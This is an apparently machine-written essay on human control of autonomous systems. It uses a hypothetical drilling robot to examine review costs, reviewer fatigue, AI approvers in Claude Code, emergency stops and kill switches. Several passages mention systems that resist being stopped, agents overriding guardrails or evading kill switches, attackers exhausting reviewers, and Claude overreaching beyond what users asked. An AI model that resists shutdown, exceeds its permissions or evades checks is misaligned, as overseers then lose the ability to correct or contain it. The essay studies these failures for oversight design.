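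It is also unclear exactly where the line falls. The table in the paper puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, but the text describes full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". Most of the applications that Cihon and colleagues graded could run their own code, so they should not exist under the table's definition. The text's definition would accept an agent that writes code inside an isolated computer, as long as the isolation holds. This definition is easier to defend, but it makes the case against full autonomy depend on how reliable the constraints are.

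### Control as a separate axis

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, thinks one-dimensional scales of automation mislead designers. He blames Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for spreading the belief that more automation must mean less human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and usually wants a design to score high on both.

People can keep control of a system that does much of its work automatically. A phone camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands automatically, but the photographer sees the picture before taking it, can touch the screen to focus on a face instead of a bush, and can adjust the brightness afterwards. Similarly, lift software selects which car to send and keeps the doors shut between floors, but passengers choose where to go and firefighters can override it.

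A quarry robot could show its planned holes on a tablet, let the operator drag one away from a cable, and then work out the new route and drilling speed itself. This would give the operator more say over where the holes go than a yes-or-no button would, and take less work than a joystick.

Shneiderman makes exceptions for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which must act too quickly for anyone to intervene. For these, he asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention the system, and Boeing hadn't trained pilots to override it. Excessive human control can also kill people, which is why some aircraft block reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the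 plane is on the ground.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these two failures over-automation and over-control. As an example of over-automation, *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader can react. Shneiderman also discusses such crashes, but notes that market managers with good logs can often repair the damage, which a pipeline company cannot do in the same way after an oil spill.

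Shneiderman and Mitchell's group disagree less than they seem to, because his "automation" differs somewhat from autonomy. He places landmines at the low end of automation, beside clocks and mousetraps, although a landmine explodes without anyone's involvement. His axis seems to measure how much sophisticated work a machine does. A camera does a lot of this work but lets the photographer choose the picture. For any single decision, more machine autonomy still leaves less for a person to decide. Shneiderman usefully points out that people can keep the decisions they care about and hand over the rest.

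He acknowledges that no objective measures of control and autonomy exist yet, so a supplier could claim "high control" for any robot with an attractive screen. The tablet is also useless once the robot is behind the ridge. The robot is then in the same category as the airbag, and its owner has to rely on design and testing.

### Control as a relation to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers an account of control that doesn't require a person to be on hand to intervene. Campaigners and diplomats had been calling for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. The two philosophers adapted a theory of moral responsibility which holds that people control their actions if the process behind them is their own and responds to reasons. They proposed two conditions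 for human control of machines.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

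Suppose the desert robot is behind the ridge and about to drill. Its owner wants copper, but doesn't want to burst a pipe or injure a herder to get it. To test whether the robot tracks these reasons, we can ask whether it would move if there were a steel or plastic pipe under the spot, or a herder's tent on it. If it would move for the steel pipe and the tent but can't detect plastic, it tracks the owner's reasons only partly. The missing radio link doesn't affect the result, and neither would the signal delay on Mars.

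Tracing can fail even when many people were involved. For example, the maker may know that the robot's sensors miss plastic pipes but not where the robot will work, while the owner knows that a plastic pipe crosses the field but not that the sensors will miss it. The robot could then cut the pipe without anyone having understood that it might. A simple remedy would be for the maker to list the sensors' limits and for the owner to sign the list before each trip.

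By these conditions, a robot that nobody can stop may be under better control than one in the quarry whose operator approves every hole without looking. That is an advantage over judging control by how many buttons the operator has. But if a fault makes a well-designed robot drill into a pipe, knowing who was responsible won't limit the leak. Tracking is also hard to verify, because testers can try only the situations they think of. The owner, the herder and the pipeline company may also have conflicting reasons, and the two conditions alone provide no way to rank them. The conditions are more useful for deciding whether to send a robot where nobody can stop it than as a substitute for a kill switch.

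### Weighing harm against the cost of review

Someone has to pay for each approval, and a robot that waits for one isn't drilling. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, accordingly discuss where to place approvals as part of the economics of delegation. In its simplest form, a cost-balance rule is to choose the degree of autonomy, a, that minimises

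C(a) = H(a) + R(a)

- a is the share of decisions that the system makes without review, from 0 to 1
- H(a) is the expected harm from those decisions
- R(a) is the cost of reviewing the rest
- C(a) is the total cost

If the owner stops reviewing the safest decisions first, each further step adds more expected harm than the last. The total is lowest when the next decision would add exactly as much expected harm as its review would cost:

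p × L = r

Here p is the chance that the decision causes harm, L is the loss if it does, and r is the cost of reviewing the decision.

Suppose the desert owner plans 100 holes. The chance of hitting a pipe rises evenly from zero for the safest hole to 2% for the riskiest, and a hit costs $40,000. Reviewing a hole costs $400, mostly because the robot has to drive back into radio range. Assume for now that review catches every bad hole. If the robot drills the safest share *a* of the holes without review, it drills 100*a* holes with an average risk of *a*%, so the expected cost of hits, H(*a*), is $40,000 × *a*². The cost of reviewing the rest, R(*a*), is $40,000 × (1 − *a*).

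| Holes drilled without review | Expected harm | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 25 | $2,500 | $30,000 | $32,500 |
| 50 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 75 | $22,500 | $10,000 | $32,500 |
| 100 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The owner should review the 50 holes with a risk above 1% and let the robot drill the others. L has to include everybody's losses, because otherwise an owner who expects the pipeline company to pay for half the damage will let the robot drill all 100.

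The result also changes if a careless reviewer catches only half of the bad holes. Each review then prevents half as much harm and is worth $400 only when the risk exceeds 2%. No hole is that risky, so the cheapest choice is to review none of them. Even so, improving the reviewer might be more sensible than giving the robot more autonomy.

The rule fails when the possible harm has no upper limit. Suppose a hole has a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, a 0.1% chance of causing $100,000, a 0.01% chance of causing $1 million, and so on. Each step adds $100 to the expected harm. An analyst who stops after three steps gets $300 and skips the $400 review, while one who counts six gets $600 and orders it. If the steps never end, the expected harm is infinite. Unless reviews catch every error, it is infinite for reviewed holes too, so no value of a is better than any other. A drilling robot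 can't do infinite damage, but there is no agreed figure for L in a case like the false missile alarm.

Not knowing p causes trouble much sooner. After 100 similar holes without a hit, the owner can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3%. The expected harm of the next hole could then be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $1,200, so a $400 review could be a waste of money or well worth its price. The owner could first limit the robot's reach, for instance by fencing it off from the pipeline, so that a bad guess about p would do little harm.

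### The dispute of November 2026

AI company leaders recently argued in public about delegating much more to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Her unnamed sources said the reasoning is that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over these decisions to giving up driving when self-driving cars are safer.

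Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Altman's colleague Dean Ball had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. In an October lecture, he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*). He turned the lecture into an essay a week before the dispute (Ball, 2026, *The Silent Consensus*).

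Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the day of the report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he also considers governance by AI "a terrible idea". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his examples of tasks where he thinks more autonomy is often desirable and would save many lives: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He would still consider limiting AI that builds the next generation of AI, and slowing some deployments to give workers time to adapt.

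Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The rivals seem to agree with him about governance, so the dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest. But his earlier remarks were more mixed than his reply. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if the decisions are worse as a result. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his previous remarks on the topic.

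The distinction between a task and government is clear at the extremes. An AI that chooses where to drill on its owner's land is performing a task, while one that decides which towns must accept a mine is governing. In between, ten thousand robots that each choose the best site for their owners could together determine which valleys get mined, even though nobody decided to let AI make land policy. A rule that covers only single tasks would not address this combined effect.

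For tasks, Amodei compares lives saved with risks, much as the cost-balance rule does. He refuses that comparison for government, and says society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. That seems right to me, because the self-driving analogy falls short for government. A passenger can choose another car, but a society that has handed over its government may be unable to take it back.

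### What the disagreement turns on

Most of these positions would differ less if people knew how well human supervision works. Mitchell's group and Shneiderman both rely on people who can notice an error and say no. In the drilling example, reviewing any holes was no longer justified when the reviewer missed half of the bad ones.

A reliable stop would change the numbers just as much. Suppose a sensor halts the drill as soon as it touches a pipe and cuts the cost of a hit from $40,000 to $4,000. Even with a perfect reviewer, a $400 review is then worthwhile only if a hole's risk is above 10%, so the robot could drill all 100 holes alone. If the sensor works only half the time, the average hit costs $22,000, and the owner should still review the nine riskiest holes.

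That calculation assumes that the stop fails at random. A system that resists being stopped could make it fail when the damage would be greatest, and an average from ordinary trials would then be worthless. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that an agent may override its guardrails. The off-switch game is a mathematical model that researchers have used to study when a machine would accept being switched off. If the robot would not accept it, a good sensor on the drill does not justify letting the robot work out of sight.

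## Whether people who approve or watch really control the system

A robot that waits for approval before each hole has a person in the loop, even if that person can't tell a good hole from a bad one. In the cost example, a reviewer who missed half of the bad holes wasn't worth paying. Researchers have measured how many problems people catch in control rooms, cars and, recently, software development, and some reviewers catch far fewer than half.

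### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Industrial plants had this problem first. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

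Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of what the machine is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who is called to the joystick by an alarm, when the robot is already sliding towards a ditch, doesn't have time to do this.

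Bainbridge's most serious objection is that if the owner installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it. She called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task". The task is more manageable when the operator has information the computer lacks. For example, a geologist may be unable to improve on a robot's analysis of rocks but still remember where electricians laid a cable.

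Her paper drew on scattered studies, and researchers later tested its main claim by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and correlated the ranks with performance, using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Higher degrees of automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine experiments). People also tended to be less aware of the situation at higher degrees of automation (−0.29), though two of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found the opposite.

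The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for breakdowns. An owner who expects the operator to take over in an emergency should therefore be more cautious about letting the robot choose sites than about letting it map the ore. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 could easily change with more data. The correlations also measure how consistently performance changed as automation increased, not how much it changed.

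### Drivers taking back control

Cars provide much more data on people who have to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who resume control after a request from the car. In one large set of studies, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. Most distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, so a car that allows only the average takeover time will leave some drivers too little time. Asking much earlier doesn't fully solve this, since drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm.

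A driver can still be in danger after taking over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, mostly in North America. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the one ahead if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

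Most of these drivers regained control. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts ended within five seconds. But the data contain only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who should have intervened and didn't.

Those drivers matter most when the system fails silently, without detecting the fault. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%, but a silent failure triggers no alert. In an experiment described in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), the lane-keeping failed silently, and drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and left their lane more often. A person on the loop therefore has the least control over the faults that the machine can't detect. If the quarry robot misreads its position by ten metres, it will still appear to the operator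 to be drilling normally.

### The dangerous command

A person in the loop seems to have an easier job, because the system stops for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test so far of whether people use that chance to intervene. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment, where they approved or refused its commands. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what.

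Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action in place of the user. The table gives the results, including four counts (137, 110, 116 and 910) that were calculated from the ones Anthropic published.

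| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

Using the testers as a backup to the automated check would have helped very little. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5%. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

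The testers also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly probably get there sooner, but it fits Bainbridge's account of attention.

Anthropic's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful person would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But 62% have skipped some prompts, either by turning off permission checks at some point or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

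The experiment has important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. People protecting their own work might check more carefully. The experiment tested only one interface, which showed people commands, and a different display might have produced a very different result. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for both the people and the automated check to catch. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was deciding whether to make the automated check its default.

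Data from real work suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the data exclude unflagged sessions.

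### What 89% means over five commands

A check that stops 89% of dangerous commands is much better than the testers, but it is not reliable enough to be the only protection. If five dangerous commands arrive and the check's results are independent, it has about a 56% chance (0.89⁵) of stopping all five, so at least one gets through about 44% of the time. Reviewers who catch 13.6% would almost certainly let at least one through. To bring the chance below 5%, the check would have to stop about 99% of dangerous commands.

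Real failures are rarely independent. If the check can't interpret a certain kind of command, it may miss all five of that kind. In the extreme case, the check either catches all five or misses all five, so the chance of any getting through drops to 11%, but if one gets through, they all do. For the prospecting robot, five bad holes along the same unmapped cable would be less likely than five unrelated ones to cause at least one accident, but more likely to cause five.

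An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests. Fifty harmless requests might be enough to get a tired reviewer to approve a dangerous one.

### Replacing approvals or making them larger

Anthropic's results support two different conclusions. One is that step-by-step approval is weak control and developers should replace it with automated checks and firm limits. The other is that people can control an AI system if it asks them to make fewer, larger decisions.

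Supporters of replacement can point out that asking for approval more often may make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets 300 requests may be less safe than one who gets five, because each request uses up attention. Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation for the robot. Suppose one hole in a long campaign would hit a cable, and the robot reaches it after more than 50 others. An operator who must approve every hole has about a 5% chance of refusing that one. If a program sends her only the few holes it rates riskiest, she is still fresh and has about a 17% chance of refusing the bad one if she sees it. The second arrangement is safer if the program flags the bad hole more than about 30% of the time. The operator is unlikely to refuse the bad hole in either case, though, and a fence that keeps the drill away from cables would be better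 than both arrangements.

Software developers already set limits of this kind with a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer in which an agent can act freely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that sandboxing cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. A sandbox doesn't depend on a person staying alert, but it has to be set up correctly, and it can't contain an agent whose job is to change something outside it.

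The argument for larger decisions rests mainly on the gap between 3% and 39%. People clearly push back on plans, but they may do so because they prefer another approach, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested people using AI agents for everyday tasks, and some participants overlooked faulty plans and a travel itinerary that conflicted with the instructions. The paper suggests that plausible plans can mislead users into trusting them. Similarly, the robot's plan for the day might look sensible even if its route crosses a cable.

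Showing people more information doesn't always help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result. Thirty-six people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for specific evidence.

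People catch more overreach in some conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of these, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. The prompts were in plain language and there were only 18 of them, which may have helped. The studies are hard to compare directly because buying a lounge pass, unlike deleting a database, is a matter of taste.

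A second group in Yan's study saw only the actions that an AI model had escalated. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions, and people still approved 46% of them. Better detection did not stop the approved actions, because a person made the final decision.

The two conclusions are compatible, and it is probably sensible to combine them. Automated checks and fences should handle the single steps, where people do worst. People should decide where the robot may drill, and use a screen that shows what lies underneath when approving the few holes that could do serious damage. There is good evidence that routine step-by-step approval is a weak control, but much less evidence that approving plans is a strong one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also makes a fair case for supervision during the work, since nobody can list every possible failure beforehand.

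### When another AI does the approving

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. So for many users, an AI is now the approver unless they choose otherwise. If three blocks in a row or twenty in a session leave Claude unable to make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

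How well an AI approver works depends heavily on what it has to judge. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested the approvers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The tasks included cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and an action was out of bounds if it touched something outside the permitted set, such as another person's files. Claude Code's approver let through 54% of the out-of-bounds actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. Using stronger models did not consistently help.

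The approvers missed forbidden actions mainly because nobody had told them the limits. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added one sentence stating what the agent could touch, the approvers missed only 8% to 26% of the 132 and blocked fewer legitimate actions. With the same sentence in place from the start, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs.

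This explains how the same kind of check can catch 89% of commands in one test and miss most in another. Anyone can see that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous, but whether the robot may drill in the north-east corner depends on what the owner has agreed with the neighbours, and no model can work that out from the rocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar pattern in 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

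Writing the limits down is therefore one of the most useful things a person can still do. It is difficult, though, and the researchers who wrote Yang's sentences had the advantage of already knowing the right answers. In Yan's study, a third group could set standing rules in advance for things like spending money or deleting files, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of the assistant's requests and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups.

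Approval by an AI shouldn't count as having a person in the loop. The robot and its approver form one system, and nobody outside that system approves the hole. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, replacing the operator with an AI approver moves the choice of site from level 5 to level 7 if the operator gets a report afterwards, and higher if she doesn't. A role-based grade also has to change, because the approver is no longer a person.

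A system can move up an autonomy grade and become safer. Claude Code had a lower grade when Anthropic's testers approved its commands than it would have had in auto mode, but the testers let through about eight times as many dangerous commands. The grade should still record what people do, without counting an AI approver as a person. A separate entry should describe the automated check, including its miss rate and the kinds of action used to measure it. A buyer could then compare "operator approves each hole" with "AI checks each hole, misses 11% of obvious hazards" and decide which to trust near a pipeline.

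An AI approver also recreates Bainbridge's problem for the person monitoring it, who has to notice the failures of a machine that is usually right. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Field data that would settle it

A decisive study would randomly assign people working on their own projects to one of four approval methods. One group would approve each step, another would approve plans, a third would rely on an AI check, and a fourth would combine the AI check with plan approval. The researchers would define serious harm beforehand and audit a random sample of all sessions, including ones that no safety system had flagged. They would also count the legitimate actions that each method blocked, since a check could catch every danger by refusing everything.

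Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose one session in 10,000 causes serious harm under one method and one in 20,000 under another. Researchers would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. An AI company with millions of users could collect that many sessions, but the owner of a few robots couldn't.

A robot's owner could still test the operator with false requests. Once a month, the console would show her a request to drill over a known cable, with the drill locked so a wrong answer would do no harm. After a year or two, the owner would have a rough idea of whether she catches most bad holes or almost none. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The tests would therefore have to be rare, and the operator would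 have to know that they happen. She might then check every request more carefully, and the measured rate would apply only while the testing continued.

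## Whether a stop can work in time

An operator who notices a bad hole still has to stop the drill before it does damage. Factories have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies, and their safety standards cover both the stop button and how the machine stops moving.

### Three ways to stop a machine

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function* describes an emergency stop as one that a person triggers by hand to shut a machine down as fast as possible when there is danger. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises the 2006 edition, since replaced, under which the button should be red on yellow where practicable and designers have to provide for testing it and preventing accidental presses. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO 13850:2006*, that edition did not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would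 not lessen the risk, an exemption that a drill on Mars with its stop button on Earth would come close to meeting.

A second standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. The table follows the definitions in wenglor's *Stop Category* and applies them to the prospecting robot.

| Category | What the machine does | The robot's drill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | The bit runs down by itself |
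| 1 | Reaches a safe state under power, then loses power | The motors stop the bit and lift it clear of the hole, then switch off |
| 2 | Stops under power and keeps it | The bit stops in the hole, ready to resume |

Categories 0 and 1 are suitable for emergencies. Category 2 is only for changing the operating mode, presumably because a machine that still has power could start again after a fault or a stray command.

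Cutting the power at once can be dangerous, because a motor without power stops in an uncontrolled way unless something slows it mechanically, as Eaton points out. If the robot's drill bit is half a metre down, loose rock can settle around it and jam it, pinning the robot to the ground. Stored energy is another danger. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, warns in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that a robot arm can drop on a worker when its hydraulic pressure fails, and that springs and pressurised cylinders can hold hazardous energy. Good design removes some of these dangers, for example by using brakes with springs that clamp the robot's wheels whenever the current fails.

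A controlled stop, by contrast, needs a working motor and controller. If the controller is at fault, only cutting the power will help. The robot could combine the two by attempting a controlled stop while a separate timer cuts the power after three seconds, whether or not the bit is out of the hole. If the drill has caught somebody's sleeve, though, three seconds is too long. Schneider Electric notes that the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment of the machine.

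Engineers don't treat the emergency stop as the main protection. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a backup, and *Safety manual for robot* warns against using it as a substitute for other safeguards. By the same reasoning, an owner who wants the robot to drill near a pipeline should fence off the pipeline before considering the stop button.

### Stop time in the three settings

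Stop time, T, is the sum of four delays:

T = detection + decision + transmission + halting

If harm builds up at a steady rate, r, the total harm is

H = r × T

Suppose the robot strays onto ground that its wheels ruin, and that each extra metre does the same damage. It drives at 4.2 centimetres per second, the maximum wheel speed of the Perseverance rover according to NASA JPL's *Mobility*. Mars is 20 light-minutes away in this example, and the other times are invented.

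| | Quarry | Desert, radio working | Desert, behind the ridge | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 s | 10 s | 60 min | 20 min |
| Decision | 1 s | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Transmission | almost 0 | 1 s | 1 s | 20 min |
| Halting | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Stop time** | **4 s** | **17 s** | **about 60 min** | **about 40 min** |
| **Ground ruined** | **17 cm** | **71 cm** | **about 150 m** | **about 100 m** |

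When Mars is 20 light-minutes away, towards the far end of its range, the robot covers 50 metres while its picture travels to Earth and another 50 while the command travels back. At the average distance, the signal takes 12.5 minutes each way and the robot covers about 63 metres in total. These are best cases, because they assume that somebody on Earth is watching for the picture and reacts within five seconds.

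The robot behind the ridge does more damage than the one on Mars because its operator sees nothing until the link returns. The signal delay to Mars has a known maximum, but a robot with a broken radio may never regain contact.

Better brakes that cut the halting time to half a second would reduce the damage in the quarry by an eighth, but would make no noticeable difference on Mars. An owner should therefore measure all four delays before paying to shorten any of them.

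Harm often happens all at once, so a stop has to finish before the harm begins. Stopping a drill a second after it cuts a cable doesn't save the cable. If the robot is heading for a cliff 30 metres away, it will reach the edge in about 12 minutes. That is plenty of time for the desert operator with a working radio to stop it, but the Mars team can't stop it in time.

Slowing the machine also gives people more time to react. OSHA's manual limits a robot to 250 millimetres per second while a worker stands nearby teaching it movements, so that the worker can get out of the way. The Mars team's robot would have to move at about 1.2 centimetres per second for the team to stop it within 30 metres. The team could also keep it further from the cliff. OSHA counts the distance a robot travels after its limiting device triggers as part of the robot's space, and a boundary around a pipeline should also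 allow for the stopping distance.

### Stopping without a signal

Better radio equipment cannot shorten the time a signal takes to reach Mars, so the stop has to be on board. A tilt switch that detects a slope in half a second and halts the wheels in one more second would let the robot travel only about 6 centimetres, whether it was in a quarry or on Mars. But on-board detection can take longer. Perseverance takes a few seconds to process pictures while its wheels turn, so at full speed it can travel more than 10 centimetres before it has worked out its position.

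Like the quarry's stop button, the on-board stop should bypass the planning software. OSHA's manual describes *limiting devices* that stop all of a robot's motion and don't depend on its control program. A tilt switch wired straight to the motors would meet that description.

An on-board sensor can respond only to dangers that its designers foresaw. The tilt switch would not react if a herder had pitched a tent on flat ground. The owner therefore still needs a way to stop the robot for reasons the designers did not foresee.

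### Watchdogs and keep-alive signals

A stop command fails if it doesn't arrive. Engineers can instead design the machine to run only while it keeps receiving a signal.

A *watchdog* is a timer that a program has to keep resetting. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and a separate circuit halts or restarts the machine. A *keep-alive signal* works the same way, but it comes from people or equipment outside the machine. The control room might send the robot a message every minute, and the robot would halt if one didn't arrive. Factory robots have a manual version, a three-position *enabling device* that a worker holds while standing near a moving robot. The robot moves only while the switch is in its middle position, and stops if the worker lets go or squeezes too hard, as someone might when fainting or panicking.

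A keep-alive signal gives the operator a kill switch that works even when a ridge blocks the signal, because the robot stops whenever it loses the signal. The robot must be able to check that each message is genuine. Otherwise, anyone with a transmitter, or a fault in the robot's own software, could keep it running.

The timer can also cause false stops. Suppose the robot works a ten-hour day, gets one message a minute, and loses 1% of them to interference. If it halts at the first missing message, it will make about six false stops a day. An operator who has to restart it that often will probably look for a way to bypass the timer. If it halts only after three missing messages in a row, a false stop should happen about once in four and a half years, as long as the losses are independent. But the robot may then travel for three minutes after the last message instead of one, covering about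 7.6 metres instead of 2.5.

Behind the ridge, every message fails for an hour, so the losses aren't independent, and a three-minute timer would halt the robot on every trip. The owner could set the timer to 70 minutes just before the robot leaves and add an on-board limit on how far it can go. On Mars, withholding a keep-alive signal would stop a robot no sooner than sending a stop command, because 20 minutes' worth of messages are already on their way when Earth stops sending.

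A false stop can also be dangerous. If the robot halts on a road that lorries use, somebody may drive into it. A missing signal should therefore usually trigger a controlled stop in a safe place, with an immediate cut-off only if the robot can't do that.

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, a 2015 code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, already recommends something close to this. The code, which covers autonomous drills in mines and quarries, recommends that controls be at least as safe as those of a conventional operation even when communications fail. It also recommends that equipment shut down to a safe condition if part of the system fails.

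### Stopping a software agent

A software agent's stop time has the same four parts as a vehicle's. People can stop a larger or smaller part of the agent, but something may keep running after each kind of stop.

| What people stop | What ends | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A process | One running program | Programs it has started, or a scheduler that restarts it |
| A session | One job | The agent's other jobs |
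| A fleet | Every copy that the company runs | Copies on other people's computers |
| Credentials | Access to services that need those passwords or keys | The program itself, and anything it can do without them |

Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from acting on services that then refuse its key, though it can go on planning. The block may not take effect at once, because some services accept a temporary key until it expires.

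Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which combines these methods. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an operator can halt one request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only for services that check those credentials, so an agent that found another way in would be unaffected.

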